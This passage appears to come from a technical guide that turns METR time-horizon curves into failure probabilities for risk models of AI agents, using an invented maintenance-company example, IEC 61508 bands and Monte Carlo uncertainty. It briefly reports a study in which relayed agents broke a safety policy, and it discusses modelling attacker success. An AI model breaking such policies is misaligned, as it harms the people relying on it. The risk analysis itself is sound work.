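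One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p trials, or 470 for 1%, and two raise it to about 6.3/p. An agent that is only slightly better than required is also unlikely to pass the test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, compared with 74% at a true rate of 0.1%. If the company changes the agent in response to a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier successes came from a different system.

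For the maintenance company, time is the main obstacle. It receives 600 five-minute tickets a year, so 300 trials would take six months and 30,000 would take 50 years. Running the agent on copies of old tickets is faster, but someone still has to judge the results. If each check takes five minutes, 300 checks take 25 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

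Running the same few tickets many times gives less evidence than running the same number of different tickets, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which one AI system attempts one task several times. If the runs were independent, with the success rates that a logistic curve predicts, about 60% of the sets would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A company that runs 50 tickets six times each has 300 runs, but if each ticket gives the same result every time, it has only 50 independent trials. A record with no failures then supports a failure rate below 6%, rather than the rate below 1% that 300 independent runs would support.

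In his note for METR, Kwa similarly wrote that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. METR has about 230 tasks in total, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Diversity matters because a narrow set can miss the kind of task the agent fails at in real use. Hamilton estimated that telling a Weibull curve from a logistic one at failure rates around 0.01% would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

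The scoring has to be more reliable than the agent. If 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken or wrongly marked, a perfect agent scores 98%. No model can then reach a 99% success rate at any task length, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. Kwa therefore wants such errors to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks. A company testing for a failure rate of 0.01% would need fewer than one scoring error in 10,000 tasks.

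Passing faulty work is a more dangerous mistake than failing correct work, because it hides failures. If automatic tests catch only half of the agent's faults, 300 clean results support a failure rate below 2% rather than below 1%. A reviewer who knows what faults to look for should examine at least a sample of the passes.

### Comparison with the IEC 61508 bands

Safety engineers already have a scale for small failure probabilities. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, gives a range for the probability of failure on demand at each level. The last column of the table adds the number of failure-free trials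 that would support the upper end of that range.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

Opus 4.6's failure probability on the running example's task mix is 10.3%, just too high for SIL 1, the weakest band. For a ten-second task, its failure probability falls in the SIL 1 band on the Weibull curve, SIL 2 on the logistic and SIL 3 on the exponential. If a safety case relied on one of these curves, the choice of curve would therefore determine the level it claimed.

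For agents, the bands are useful only as a yardstick. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, notes on a reference sheet that they apply to functions with at most one demand a year, and the maintenance agent gets 1,000. The calculation also covers a different kind of failure. Engineers combine the known failure rates of transmitters, processors and valves, which break down at random, according to how the parts are connected. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a language model, and an agent that fails a task will often fail it again in the same way.

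Even for hardware, the result depends on what the engineers assume about their tests. The Association first calculates a failure probability of 0.13% for a system with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves. Allowing for more faults that disable several parts at once raises it to 0.14%, and allowing for inspections that miss some faults raises it to 0.34%. For example, the yearly valve test does not detect internal leaks, which account for 15% of valve failures.

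### When direct testing has to take over

No published rule sets the lowest failure probability that can be read from a horizon curve, but 1% is a sensible limit. Even if an agent passed all 228 tasks in METR's suite, the result would at best support a failure rate below 1.3% for the suite as a whole. Estimates below 1% depend mainly on the choice of formula and slope, so a company that needs a rate that low should establish it by testing the agent on the task in question.

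For failure probabilities between 1% and about 5%, the curve can give a first estimate, but the company should expect it to be wrong by a factor of two or more. The five-minute tickets in the running example are in this range. Their failure probability is 4.9% with the agent's own slope and 6.0% with the Weibull curve, but only 2% with the common slope.

The limit applies to whichever figure a decision depends on. Suppose the agent also restarts a server 1,000 times a year, a ten-second task. The logistic curve predicts 7 failed restarts and the Weibull 12. Next to 103 failed tickets, a difference of 5 is too small to justify a long test, as long as a failed restart does no more harm than a failed ticket. If one failed restart can take every customer offline, the company has to measure the failure rate for restarts separately and directly.

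A test of 300 five-minute tickets would help the maintenance company choose between the two slopes. The company should expect about 15 failures if the agent's own slope is right and about 6 if the common slope is right. However, the test is unlikely to show a failure rate below 1%.

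## Correcting for differences between the benchmark and the deployment

The 10.3% failure probability applies to a queue of tasks like METR's. METR designed its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and nearly all of them involve software. Nguyen and Fithian define a success curve only for a stated distribution of tasks, so the same agent will have a different curve for tickets that are vaguer, depend on knowledge of the company's systems, or require work in a graphical program.

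The failure formula depends only on the ratio t/h, so the simplest correction is to divide the horizon h by a constant. If a deployment's tasks are as hard for the agent as benchmark tasks ten times as long, the analyst divides h by ten and leaves the task lengths unchanged. The table shows the running example with different divisors, assuming the slope stays at 0.60.

| Horizon divided by | 50% horizon | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | Task mix |
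|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 719 min | 5% | 13% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 240 min | 9% | 23% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 72 min | 17% | 37% | 67% | 28% |
| 40 | 18 min | 32% | 58% | 82% | 45% |
| 100 | 7 min | 45% | 70% | 89% | 57% |

### Other kinds of work

The largest known differences are between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, similar to their horizons on METR's own suite. On benchmarks for operating websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

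Poor mouse control explains part of the gap in computer use. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where an agent can read a web page's structure instead of looking at a picture of the page.

The maintenance company's tickets are software work, so they need no domain correction. If the agent did the same amount of work by clicking through an administration console, dividing the time horizon by 40 to 100 would raise the failure probability to between 45% and 57%. Even dividing it by ten would raise the failure probability to 28% and the expected yearly loss from $51,600 to about $140,000.

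Those ratios describe models released up to the spring of 2025. Computer-use horizons were then roughly two years behind software horizons and doubling about as fast. The ratio may have changed since, so an analyst should calculate a new one from a current benchmark in the relevant domain. METR's method for estimating a horizon needs only an agent's overall score and the approximate human times of the tasks. It assumes a slope for the curve relating success rate to task length, then finds the horizon at which the curve's average success rate across the tasks equals the score.

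If all the tasks take the same time t and the agent's score is S, the horizon is

h = t · (S / (1 − S))^(1/β)

For example, Epoch AI reports that OSWorld tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds, and that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. If every task took 112 seconds, a 40% score would imply a horizon of about 70 seconds. This estimate uses the slope METR assumed, the average on its original suite. METR gives it as 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is 0.87 in the units used here and differs from Opus 4.6's slope of 0.60.

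METR found that this shortcut gave horizons on its own suite within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. The shortcut works less well when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length, or when the true slope differs from the assumed one. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, has a much steeper slope, and the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini on it.

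### When task length predicts little

Dividing the horizon assumes that difficulty increases with task length as quickly in the new domain as in METR's suite. In some domains, it increases much more slowly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. Difficulty may increase slowly here because a longer video takes more time to watch but doesn't require more steps to find the answer.

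SWE-Lancer is more troubling because it consists of software work. It contains about 1,400 freelance jobs with real payouts, and a job's price should be a reasonable guide to the hours it takes. Yet METR reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price. In his January note, Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. Until someone explains this result, a company should not use prices or invoices as a substitute for human time.

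The broadest evidence on slopes comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and had 41 language models attempt examples of them. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of the results. A response counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

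Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in task length multiplied the odds of failure by 1.3, a slope of about 0.12 in the units used here. On Opus 4.6's curve, the same increase multiplies the odds by 3.9. The fitted curve for all the models has a failure rate of 30% at five minutes and does not reach 50% until about 100 hours.

The slope also varied by occupation, and in about half of the job families it was indistinguishable from zero. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between task length and success does not carry over from one field to another.

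Some of the flatness may come from measurement error. The workers who rated the responses also supplied the task lengths, and random errors in those lengths would make the slope look shallower. The models also gave single responses instead of working through tasks with tools. Even so, the study is good evidence against applying a slope from software tasks to office work without adjusting it.

With a 72-minute horizon, the running example has a failure probability of 28% at Opus 4.6's own slope, 23% at the common slope of 0.84, and 45% at a slope of 0.12. A shallower slope raises this probability because most tasks in the queue are shorter than the horizon.

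METR's cross-domain study provides a useful cut-off. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, doubling the task length raises the odds by a factor of about 1.08. In a domain like that, an analyst should estimate a single failure rate for each type of task instead of using a horizon.

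### Messier tasks

In software, real work is usually messier than the benchmark. METR's tasks rarely penalize a single mistake, their environments seldom change unless the agent changes them, and none involves other agents. To measure the effect of these differences, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in the original suite on 16 "messiness" factors, with one point for each factor present. The factors include irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, unstated requirements, and having no way to check an answer before submitting it.

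The tasks had an average score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. By comparison, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

The loss of 8 percentage points is better applied as a change in the odds of failure than subtracted from every success rate, because an agent that almost always succeeds on a task loses fewer points than one that succeeds half the time. At a 50% success rate, losing 8 points multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.4, which on Opus 4.6's curve is equivalent to dividing the horizon by 1.7. The published horizon already reflects the benchmark's average messiness score of 3.2, so only the difference from that average matters. If the maintenance company's tickets score two points above it, the divisor is about 3 and the failure probability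 is 17%.

This correction is rough, because messiness explained only a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so the two effects are hard to separate. The raters chose the factors partly because they expected them to be hard for the models of the time, so the penalty may be too large for other models. One factor is whether a task needs human judgement to score, so a company that has already corrected for stricter reviewers should leave that factor out.

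Messiness can even help an agent. Kwa and colleagues made a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents messier by giving the files meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and then guessed. Without the report's name in the question, it searched more widely.

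### Knowledge of the project

The people who set METR's human times were new to each project, and so is the agent. The company can correct for its own developers' familiarity with their project by multiplying their times by some factor or by dividing the horizon by the same factor. Either correction gives the same result because the failure probability depends only on t/h, but applying both would count the difference twice.

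The correction would be large if the 5 minutes, 30 minutes and 4 hours in the running example had come from the company's timesheets. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own issues. Dividing the horizon by those ratios raises the failure probability from 10% to between 21% and 35%.

The ratio for people may not apply to agents, because the two struggle with different things. On those issues, contractors often had to look up what unfamiliar tools were for, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Written notes on how the company's systems fit together may therefore help an agent more than they would help an experienced contractor, though nobody has measured this for the models in question.

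A smaller difference is that benchmark times for the shortest tasks can include a lot of overhead. METR staff watched recordings of people doing benchmark tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If the company's estimate of five minutes covers only the work, the matching benchmark task would take between 7 and 20 minutes. Opus 4.6's curve gives failure probabilities of 6% and 11% at those lengths, compared with 5% at five minutes.

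### Tools and human help

A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs the loop in which it acts and sees the results. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, while a company is more likely to use a product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) compared these products with its own scaffolds on its task suite and found no significant difference in time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%.

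Switching to one of these products is therefore no reason to change h for software tasks. But the result doesn't cover every scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in a wider set of agent benchmarks where the scaffold mattered nearly as much as the model. A company should also expect a different curve if it takes away tools the agent had in the benchmark, such as the ability to run tests. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents often cannot tell whether a solution is correct when they lack clear feedback.

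The coding products may do better in ordinary use because a person is usually present. In METR's test, GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering to do further work, but there was no user to reply. A developer could have answered or pointed out a mistake. METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so the company has to measure for itself how many failures a developer would prevent.

The possible divisors overlap, so multiplying them all together would be a mistake. For example, having to search for missing information counts as messiness and also results from a lack of context, and computer-use benchmarks have their own messy features. Multiplying a domain factor of 10, a messiness factor of 3 and a context factor of 9.5 gives 285, which would raise the running example's failure probability to 70%. An analyst should apply the one or two largest corrections, avoid counting the same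 difficulty twice, and treat the result as a starting point for a trial.

### Success rates in everyday use

The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index plots Claude's success rate in real use against the time a person would need for the task, which allows a comparison with a benchmark curve. Most of the traffic came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR measured a 50% horizon of about 2 hours. In Anthropic's API data, the success rate fell to 50% at 3.5 hours, and on Claude.ai it would do so at about 19 hours.

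The 19-hour figure is much weaker than the other two because it comes from extending a straight line. But even the API figure does not mean that Claude is more reliable in use than on the benchmark. API success fell from about 60% on tasks under one hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A benchmark curve with a two-hour horizon and the common slope would fall from 76% at half an hour to 32% at five hours. Claude therefore does better than that curve on long tasks in API use and worse on short ones. For a company whose queue consists mostly of short tasks, the failure rate would be higher than on the benchmark curve, despite the longer horizon.

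Part of the difference comes from which tasks users choose. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users tend to bring long tasks to Claude only when they expect it to succeed. API customers may also choose work that is easy to automate. This selection raises the success rate on long tasks and so flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

Users of Claude.ai can also correct Claude and try again, which in effect breaks a long task into shorter ones. This may partly explain why the overall success rate was higher on Claude.ai (67%) than in the API data (49%). It cannot explain the flat API curve, because each API record contains only one request and one response.

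The third explanation is that Anthropic's way of measuring success may have flattened the curve. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and Anthropic claims only that such ratings are right in direction. Random mistakes by a judge pull high and low success rates towards the middle. If the judge were wrong 30% of the time in both directions, the benchmark curve's 76% and 32% would appear as 60% and 43%, almost exactly what Anthropic found. An error rate that high seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the flattening. Anthropic also averaged the data by type of task, which may have contributed because a type such as debugging covers both quick fixes and major rewrites.

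For these reasons, an analyst should not replace h with 3.5 or 19 hours. However, the API data are a reason to check whether the agent fails on short tasks more often than the benchmark curve predicts.

### Testing the agent on the company's own tasks

A local trial measures the combined effect of these differences. The company takes a random sample of real tickets, has the agent attempt each one once with the tools and instructions it will have in deployment, and counts the failures using its own definition of failure.

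For a trial of 60 tickets, the company could sample each length band in proportion to its share of the queue: 36 five-minute tickets, 18 thirty-minute tickets and 6 four-hour tickets. It could instead take 20 from each band to learn more about the long tasks, but it would then have to weight each band's failure rate by its share of the queue. If 2, 4 and 8 tickets failed in the three bands, the raw failure rate would be 23%, but the weighted rate would be 16%.

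Someone other than the person who set up the agent should score the results, without knowing the predicted failure rate. People who maintain the code are the best judges. When METR had solutions to its own issues graded, different maintainers' grades correlated at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. Maintainers also took only 3.5 minutes per solution, compared with 8 for contractors, so grading 60 tickets would take a maintainer three and a half hours.

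Suppose the company samples in proportion and 12 of the 60 tickets fail. The trial alone gives a failure rate of 20%, while the benchmark gives 10.3%. Bayesian updating, a standard statistical method, combines the two. The figures are invented.

The company first expresses its benchmark estimate as a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. The distribution's two parameters act like counts of earlier failures and successes. If the company decides that the benchmark estimate is worth 20 trials, the parameters are 20 × 0.103 = 2.06 failures and 17.94 successes. It then adds the 12 failures and 48 successes from the trial:

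p = (2.06 + 12) / (20 + 60) = 17.6%

The expected yearly loss rises from $51,600 to about $88,000.

The weight of 20 is a judgement about how closely the benchmark resembles the deployment. It implies that, before the trial, the company thought the true rate was very likely between about 1% and 26%. That is reasonable for ordinary software tickets. For computer use, where the benchmark estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, the company should first correct the estimate and then give it less weight. The updated figure is 19.3% with a weight of 5 and 15.2% with a weight of 60. The choice of weight matters less when the trial is larger.

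The company should also check whether the trial and the benchmark disagree by more than chance would explain. If the true rate were 10.3%, the probability of 12 or more failures in 60 tickets would be about 2%. The curve is therefore probably wrong for this queue, and the results in each band may show where.

| Human time | Tickets in the trial | Failures the curve predicts | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
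| 5 minutes | 36 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2.1 | 3 |

In this invented result, the five-minute tickets account for more than half of the extra failures. The company should review those five failures before adjusting any formula, because they may share a cause it can fix, such as a missing permission. Six four-hour tickets are too few to show much about long tasks.

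After the update, the company should not also apply the domain, messiness or context divisors, because the trial already includes their effects. It can instead work out the divisor that the trial implies. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by about 3.2, to 3.8 hours, gives the same 17.6% for this mix of tasks. If the mix changes, the company can provisionally use the curve for this shorter horizon.

The divisor is also useful when the company changes models. Old trial results do not count as trials of the new agent, but many of the differences between the company's tickets and METR's tasks will remain. If the new model had twice the published horizon and the same slope, keeping the divisor would give a failure probability of about 13%, which the company could use as the starting estimate for a new trial.

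## Entering the estimate and its range in a risk model

The benchmark curve gives the maintenance company a failure probability of 10.3% and an expected loss of $51,600 a year. If the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 20%, the loss could be about half or twice as large, so the company should enter the probability in its event tree as a range. METR's published intervals are a starting point, but they describe the 50% horizon, not the failure probability, and they leave out several sources of error.

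### How METR calculates its intervals

METR uses the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular data collected. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. As METR describes the procedure, a program first draws a new set of families at random. It draws with replacement, so some families appear more than once and, on average, more than a third do not appear. The program then redraws the tasks within each chosen family and the attempts at each chosen task, and refits h and β. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the published interval.

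The program draws whole families because an agent that solves one task in a family often solves the others. Drawing tasks individually would treat twenty similar tasks as twenty independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow.

The intervals are still wide. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes), and Kwa wrote in his January note for METR that he had no idea whether its true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR gave 8.5 to 55 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

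Mythos Preview has the narrowest of these intervals relative to its horizon, although METR considers horizons that long unreliable. The bootstrap can only redraw tasks already in the suite, so it cannot show how an agent would do on longer or harder ones. A narrow interval near the suite's limit is therefore weak evidence that the horizon is accurate.

Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because agents tend to find the same tasks hard. METR bootstraps each model separately, but a company deciding whether to replace one agent with another should apply each redrawn set of tasks to both agents and record the difference in p.

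### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals treat the recorded human time for every task as exact, but METR's March study estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which makes the 50% horizons of the strongest agents too long. Recorded times that are too short make short tasks look riskier, which makes the 80% horizons too short.

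The study tried to correct for this with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The method has three steps:

1. Multiply the recorded times by random factors, to add a known amount of extra noise.
2. Refit the curve to 200 such datasets at each noise level, and find how the horizon changes as the noise grows.
3. Extend that trend backwards, to estimate the horizon with no noise at all.

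For Opus 4.6, the correction cuts the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from 70 to 76 minutes. It also brings the 50% horizons from the ordinary logistic, ceiling, common-slope and Weibull curves closer together, so that all four lie between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added roughly as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. For the leading models, METR could not rule out any true correction from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

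In the running example, the corrected horizons give a slope of 0.77 and failure probabilities of 3%, 11% and 38% for the three task lengths. Although the 50% horizon is more than a third shorter, the failure probability for the whole mix falls from 10.3% to 8.8%, because the steeper curve predicts fewer failures on short tasks.

If the company relies on rough estimates of how long its tasks take, the uncorrected curve is the better match, because a curve fitted to noisy lengths makes approximately correct predictions for other tasks with equally noisy lengths. The corrected curve suits a company that has timed several newcomers on each kind of task.

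ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%. If someone gives up on a task after three hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR's averages exclude such attempts. Kwa says METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

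The failure probability depends only on t/h, the ratio of task length to time horizon, so METR's timing conventions largely cancel out if the company measures t the same way. A company that times newcomers should therefore use the geometric mean and leave out failed attempts, as METR does. Kwa notes that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than METR's geometric means.

### Keeping the horizon and slope together

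Drawing h and β separately, each from its own interval, produces curves that the data rule out. For an agent near the limit of the suite, a shallower curve fits the data only if its 50% horizon is longer, so the two parameters tend to move in opposite directions.

The first two rows of this table are invented bootstrap results that show the pattern. The last two swap the slopes.

| 50% horizon | Slope β | 80% horizon | Failure on the task mix |
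|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.85 | 70 minutes | 8.9% |
| 24 hours | 0.46 | 70 minutes | 11.5% |
| 6 hours | 0.46 | 18 minutes | 19.1% |
| 24 hours | 0.85 | 4 hours 42 minutes | 3.4% |

The original pairs differ by less than 3 percentage points, while the swapped pairs differ by almost 16. The average hardly changes, so checking only the mean would not reveal the mistake. Real bootstrap results follow the pattern in the first two rows less closely, because some redrawn sets of tasks are easier or harder at every length and shift the whole curve. The analyst can save h and β from each refit as a pair to preserve any relationship between them. METR publishes the code and data needed to do this.

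### A Monte Carlo procedure

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation thousands of times, each time drawing its inputs at random from their plausible ranges. One repetition for the failure probability goes as follows.

1. Draw one bootstrap result for the agent, and keep its 50% and 80% horizons together.
2. Choose the form of the curve at random from the plausible ones, and fit it through both horizons.
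3. Draw a divisor for the difference between the benchmark and the deployment, and divide both horizons by it.
4. Draw a task mix by sampling the company's tickets with replacement, then multiply all their lengths by one random factor, in case the estimates are all too long or too short.
5. Average the failure probability over that mix, and record the result as one value of p.

After 10,000 repetitions, the mean of the recorded values is the best single estimate of p, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% range. An analyst who wants to give the common slope some weight should take the draws for that slope from bootstrap fits that use it, because those fits give a shorter 50% horizon.

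For the running example, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer without a simulation. Errors in the level of the curve, in the task lengths and in the divisor all multiply t/h by some factor, so they can be combined into one. METR puts the effect of the choice of tasks at often a factor of two in each direction. If the company's task lengths could also be wrong by a factor of two, and the deployment could be easier or harder by a factor of three, the combined factor is

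exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 4.4

This treats the three errors as independent and lognormal, with each factor marking the edge of a 95% range. Multiplying the factors would give 12, but that assumes all three errors are always at their worst together.

Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 4.4 gives a failure probability of 20%, and multiplying it by 4.4 gives 5%. The mean is 10.9%, slightly above the original 10.3% because the range extends further above that estimate than below it. If the two original pairs in the table each get a quarter of the weight, the bottom of the range drops to about 4% and the top barely changes. The expected loss then has a mean of about $54,000 and a range of roughly $20,000 to $100,000.

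The divisor accounts for most of this range, and the factor of three is a judgement. Centring the divisor on 1 means treating the deployment as equally likely to be easier or harder than the benchmark. A company that expects messier tickets should centre it above 1.

Once the company has tested the agent on its own tickets, it can draw p directly from the updated beta distribution. In the invented trial with 12 failures in 60 tickets, the estimate was 17.6%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 27%. That update gave the benchmark estimate a weight of 20 trials. Matching the width of the simulated range would take a weight of about 55 trials, but the lower weight is more prudent because the simulated range includes only the errors that someone thought to list.

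### Tasks longer than any in the suite

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the curve beyond that point. The first two curves in the table give similar failure probabilities for a 30-minute task (11% and 14%) but different ones for a 40-hour task (83% and 56%).

If long tasks are a small part of the queue, the company can avoid extrapolating by assuming that the agent fails at all of them. Moving 5% of demands from five-minute to 40-hour tasks raises p to 13.4% on the extrapolated curve and to 15.1% if the agent fails at every 40-hour task. If that difference would not change any decision, the company does not need a better estimate of how often the agent fails at 40-hour tasks.

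The meaning of a time horizon becomes unclear for tasks that take months. Kwa points out that most human work that takes months involves other people. An agent with a three-year horizon might replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's data cannot show which.

### From the range to the event tree

The expected number of failures is the number of demands times p, whether or not failures are independent. If p were exactly 10.3% and failures were independent, the company would see between 84 and 122 failed tickets in nearly every year. Because p is uncertain, the number could be anywhere from about 40 to 200 a year, so this uncertainty matters far more than chance variation from year to year.

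The probability of at least one failure, however, also depends on how failures cluster. If an agent restarts a critical server 100 times, with a true failure rate of 0.7% per restart and independent failures, the chance of at least one failed restart is 50%. If the true rate is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.3%, the average is still 0.7%, but the chance of at least one failure is 10% at the lower rate and 73% at the higher rate, or 41% overall.

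The analyst should carry each simulated value of p through the whole tree and average the results at the end, because averaging p first gives the right expected number of failures but the wrong chance of having none. Murray and colleagues do this in their models. In each repetition, they draw one value for every uncertain quantity and calculate the rest of the network from those values. Their results therefore describe uncertainty about the average risk but not chance variation from year to year. They mention a second, inner loop that would add this variation.

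Branches can also depend on each other. The maintenance company assumed its reviewer misses 10% of the agent's faults, whatever the ticket's length. Suppose the reviewer actually misses 5% of faults in five-minute tickets, 10% in thirty-minute tickets and 20% in four-hour tickets. If the company tested the reviewer with faults spread across ticket lengths in the same proportions as the tickets themselves, it would measure a miss rate of 8% and calculate a yearly loss of $41,000. But the agent's faults are concentrated in the long tickets, where the reviewer misses the largest share, so the true loss is $61,000. Giving each length band its own path through the tree avoids this error.

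### Repeated runs and duplicate agents

A company might run the agent twice on each ticket, or run two copies in parallel, hoping that at least one gets it right. If each run fails half the time and the runs are independent, both fail 25% of the time. But GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, which suggests that both runs would fail much more often than that.

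If the agent cannot do a third of the tasks and fails half its runs on the mixed group, which is another third, a single run fails with probability 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 50%. Two runs on the same task both fail with probability 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/4), or about 42%. When the first run fails, the second therefore also fails about 83% of the time. More runs cannot bring the probability that they all fail below 1/3, because the agent always fails the tasks it cannot do.

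For Opus 4.6, Zhao's formula for repeated successes estimates the same effect, using his value of about 1.9 for k. The table compares the resulting chance that two runs both fail with the chance if the runs were independent.

| Human time | One run fails | Both fail, independent runs | Both fail, k = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.9% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 13.1% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| 4 hours | 34.2% | 11.7% | 29.2% |
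| Task mix | 10.3% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

A second run therefore reduces the failure probability from 10.3% to only 8.3%, provided the company can always tell which result is correct. An event tree that treats the two runs as independent would square 10.3% to get 1.1%, which understates the remaining risk by a factor of almost eight. The estimate of k is uncertain, but even at k = 1 both runs would fail on 6.3% of tickets.

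Different agents can also fail together because they share a workspace. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Zhao's, one agent worked in a test environment for up to seven steps and a second agent continued from the files it left behind. Both agents broke the safety policy in the same relay four times as often as the product of their separate rates predicts. Testing the second agent from a clean start also overestimated its own rate, giving 17.8% when the rate in the relay was 11.5%. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace gave about 12%.

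Without joint tests, the separate failure rates only set limits on how often two agents fail together. If each agent fails on 10.3% of demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand could be anything from zero to 10.3%. A cautious model of the maintenance company would use 10.3%, assuming that a duplicate agent doesn't reduce the risk until a trial shows how much it helps.

### When success is the hazard

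In a misuse model, harm follows when the agent succeeds, so the cautious assumptions reverse. An analyst who is unsure about the horizon should lean towards a longer one. The long-task end of the curve usually matters most, because serious attacks can take skilled people days or weeks.

The horizon data are weakest for long tasks. For a 40-hour task, the first two curves in the slope table give success probabilities of 17% and 44%. Assuming certain failure beyond 30 hours was cautious for the maintenance company, but here it would remove the risk being modelled, which is that the agent succeeds. A cautious alternative is to assume that the success probability stops falling at 30 hours, where Opus 4.6's central curve gives 37%. If success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer, this is an upper limit for longer tasks of the same kind, though the 37% is uncertain.

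Correcting for noise in human completion times lowers the estimated risk both in models where the harm comes from an agent failing and in models where it comes from an agent succeeding. The correction reduces the expected failure rate on the maintenance queue from 10.3% to 8.8%, and Opus 4.6's probability of success on a 40-hour task from 33% to 22%. An analyst who wants to err on the side of safety can therefore leave the correction out of either kind of model.

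Dependence between runs can also lower the risk, as when an attacker retries a task. If ten attempts each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. With the GPT-5 pattern, ten attempts at one task succeed at least once only 67% of the time, because every attempt fails on a third of tasks. Assuming independence is therefore cautious in a misuse model, although it understates risk in the maintenance model. The 67% should not be used as an upper limit for a whole campaign, because an attacker with many possible targets can look for an easy one.

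### SaferAI's mapping from benchmarks to attack steps

Few benchmark tasks closely resemble a step in a real attack, so Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, use expert judgement to relate benchmark tasks to attack steps. They first break an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps an attempt has to pass, and the damage if it succeeds. They estimate each of these without AI, using historical data and expert judgement. Then they pick a relevant benchmark for each step and select about five of its tasks, from easy to hard.

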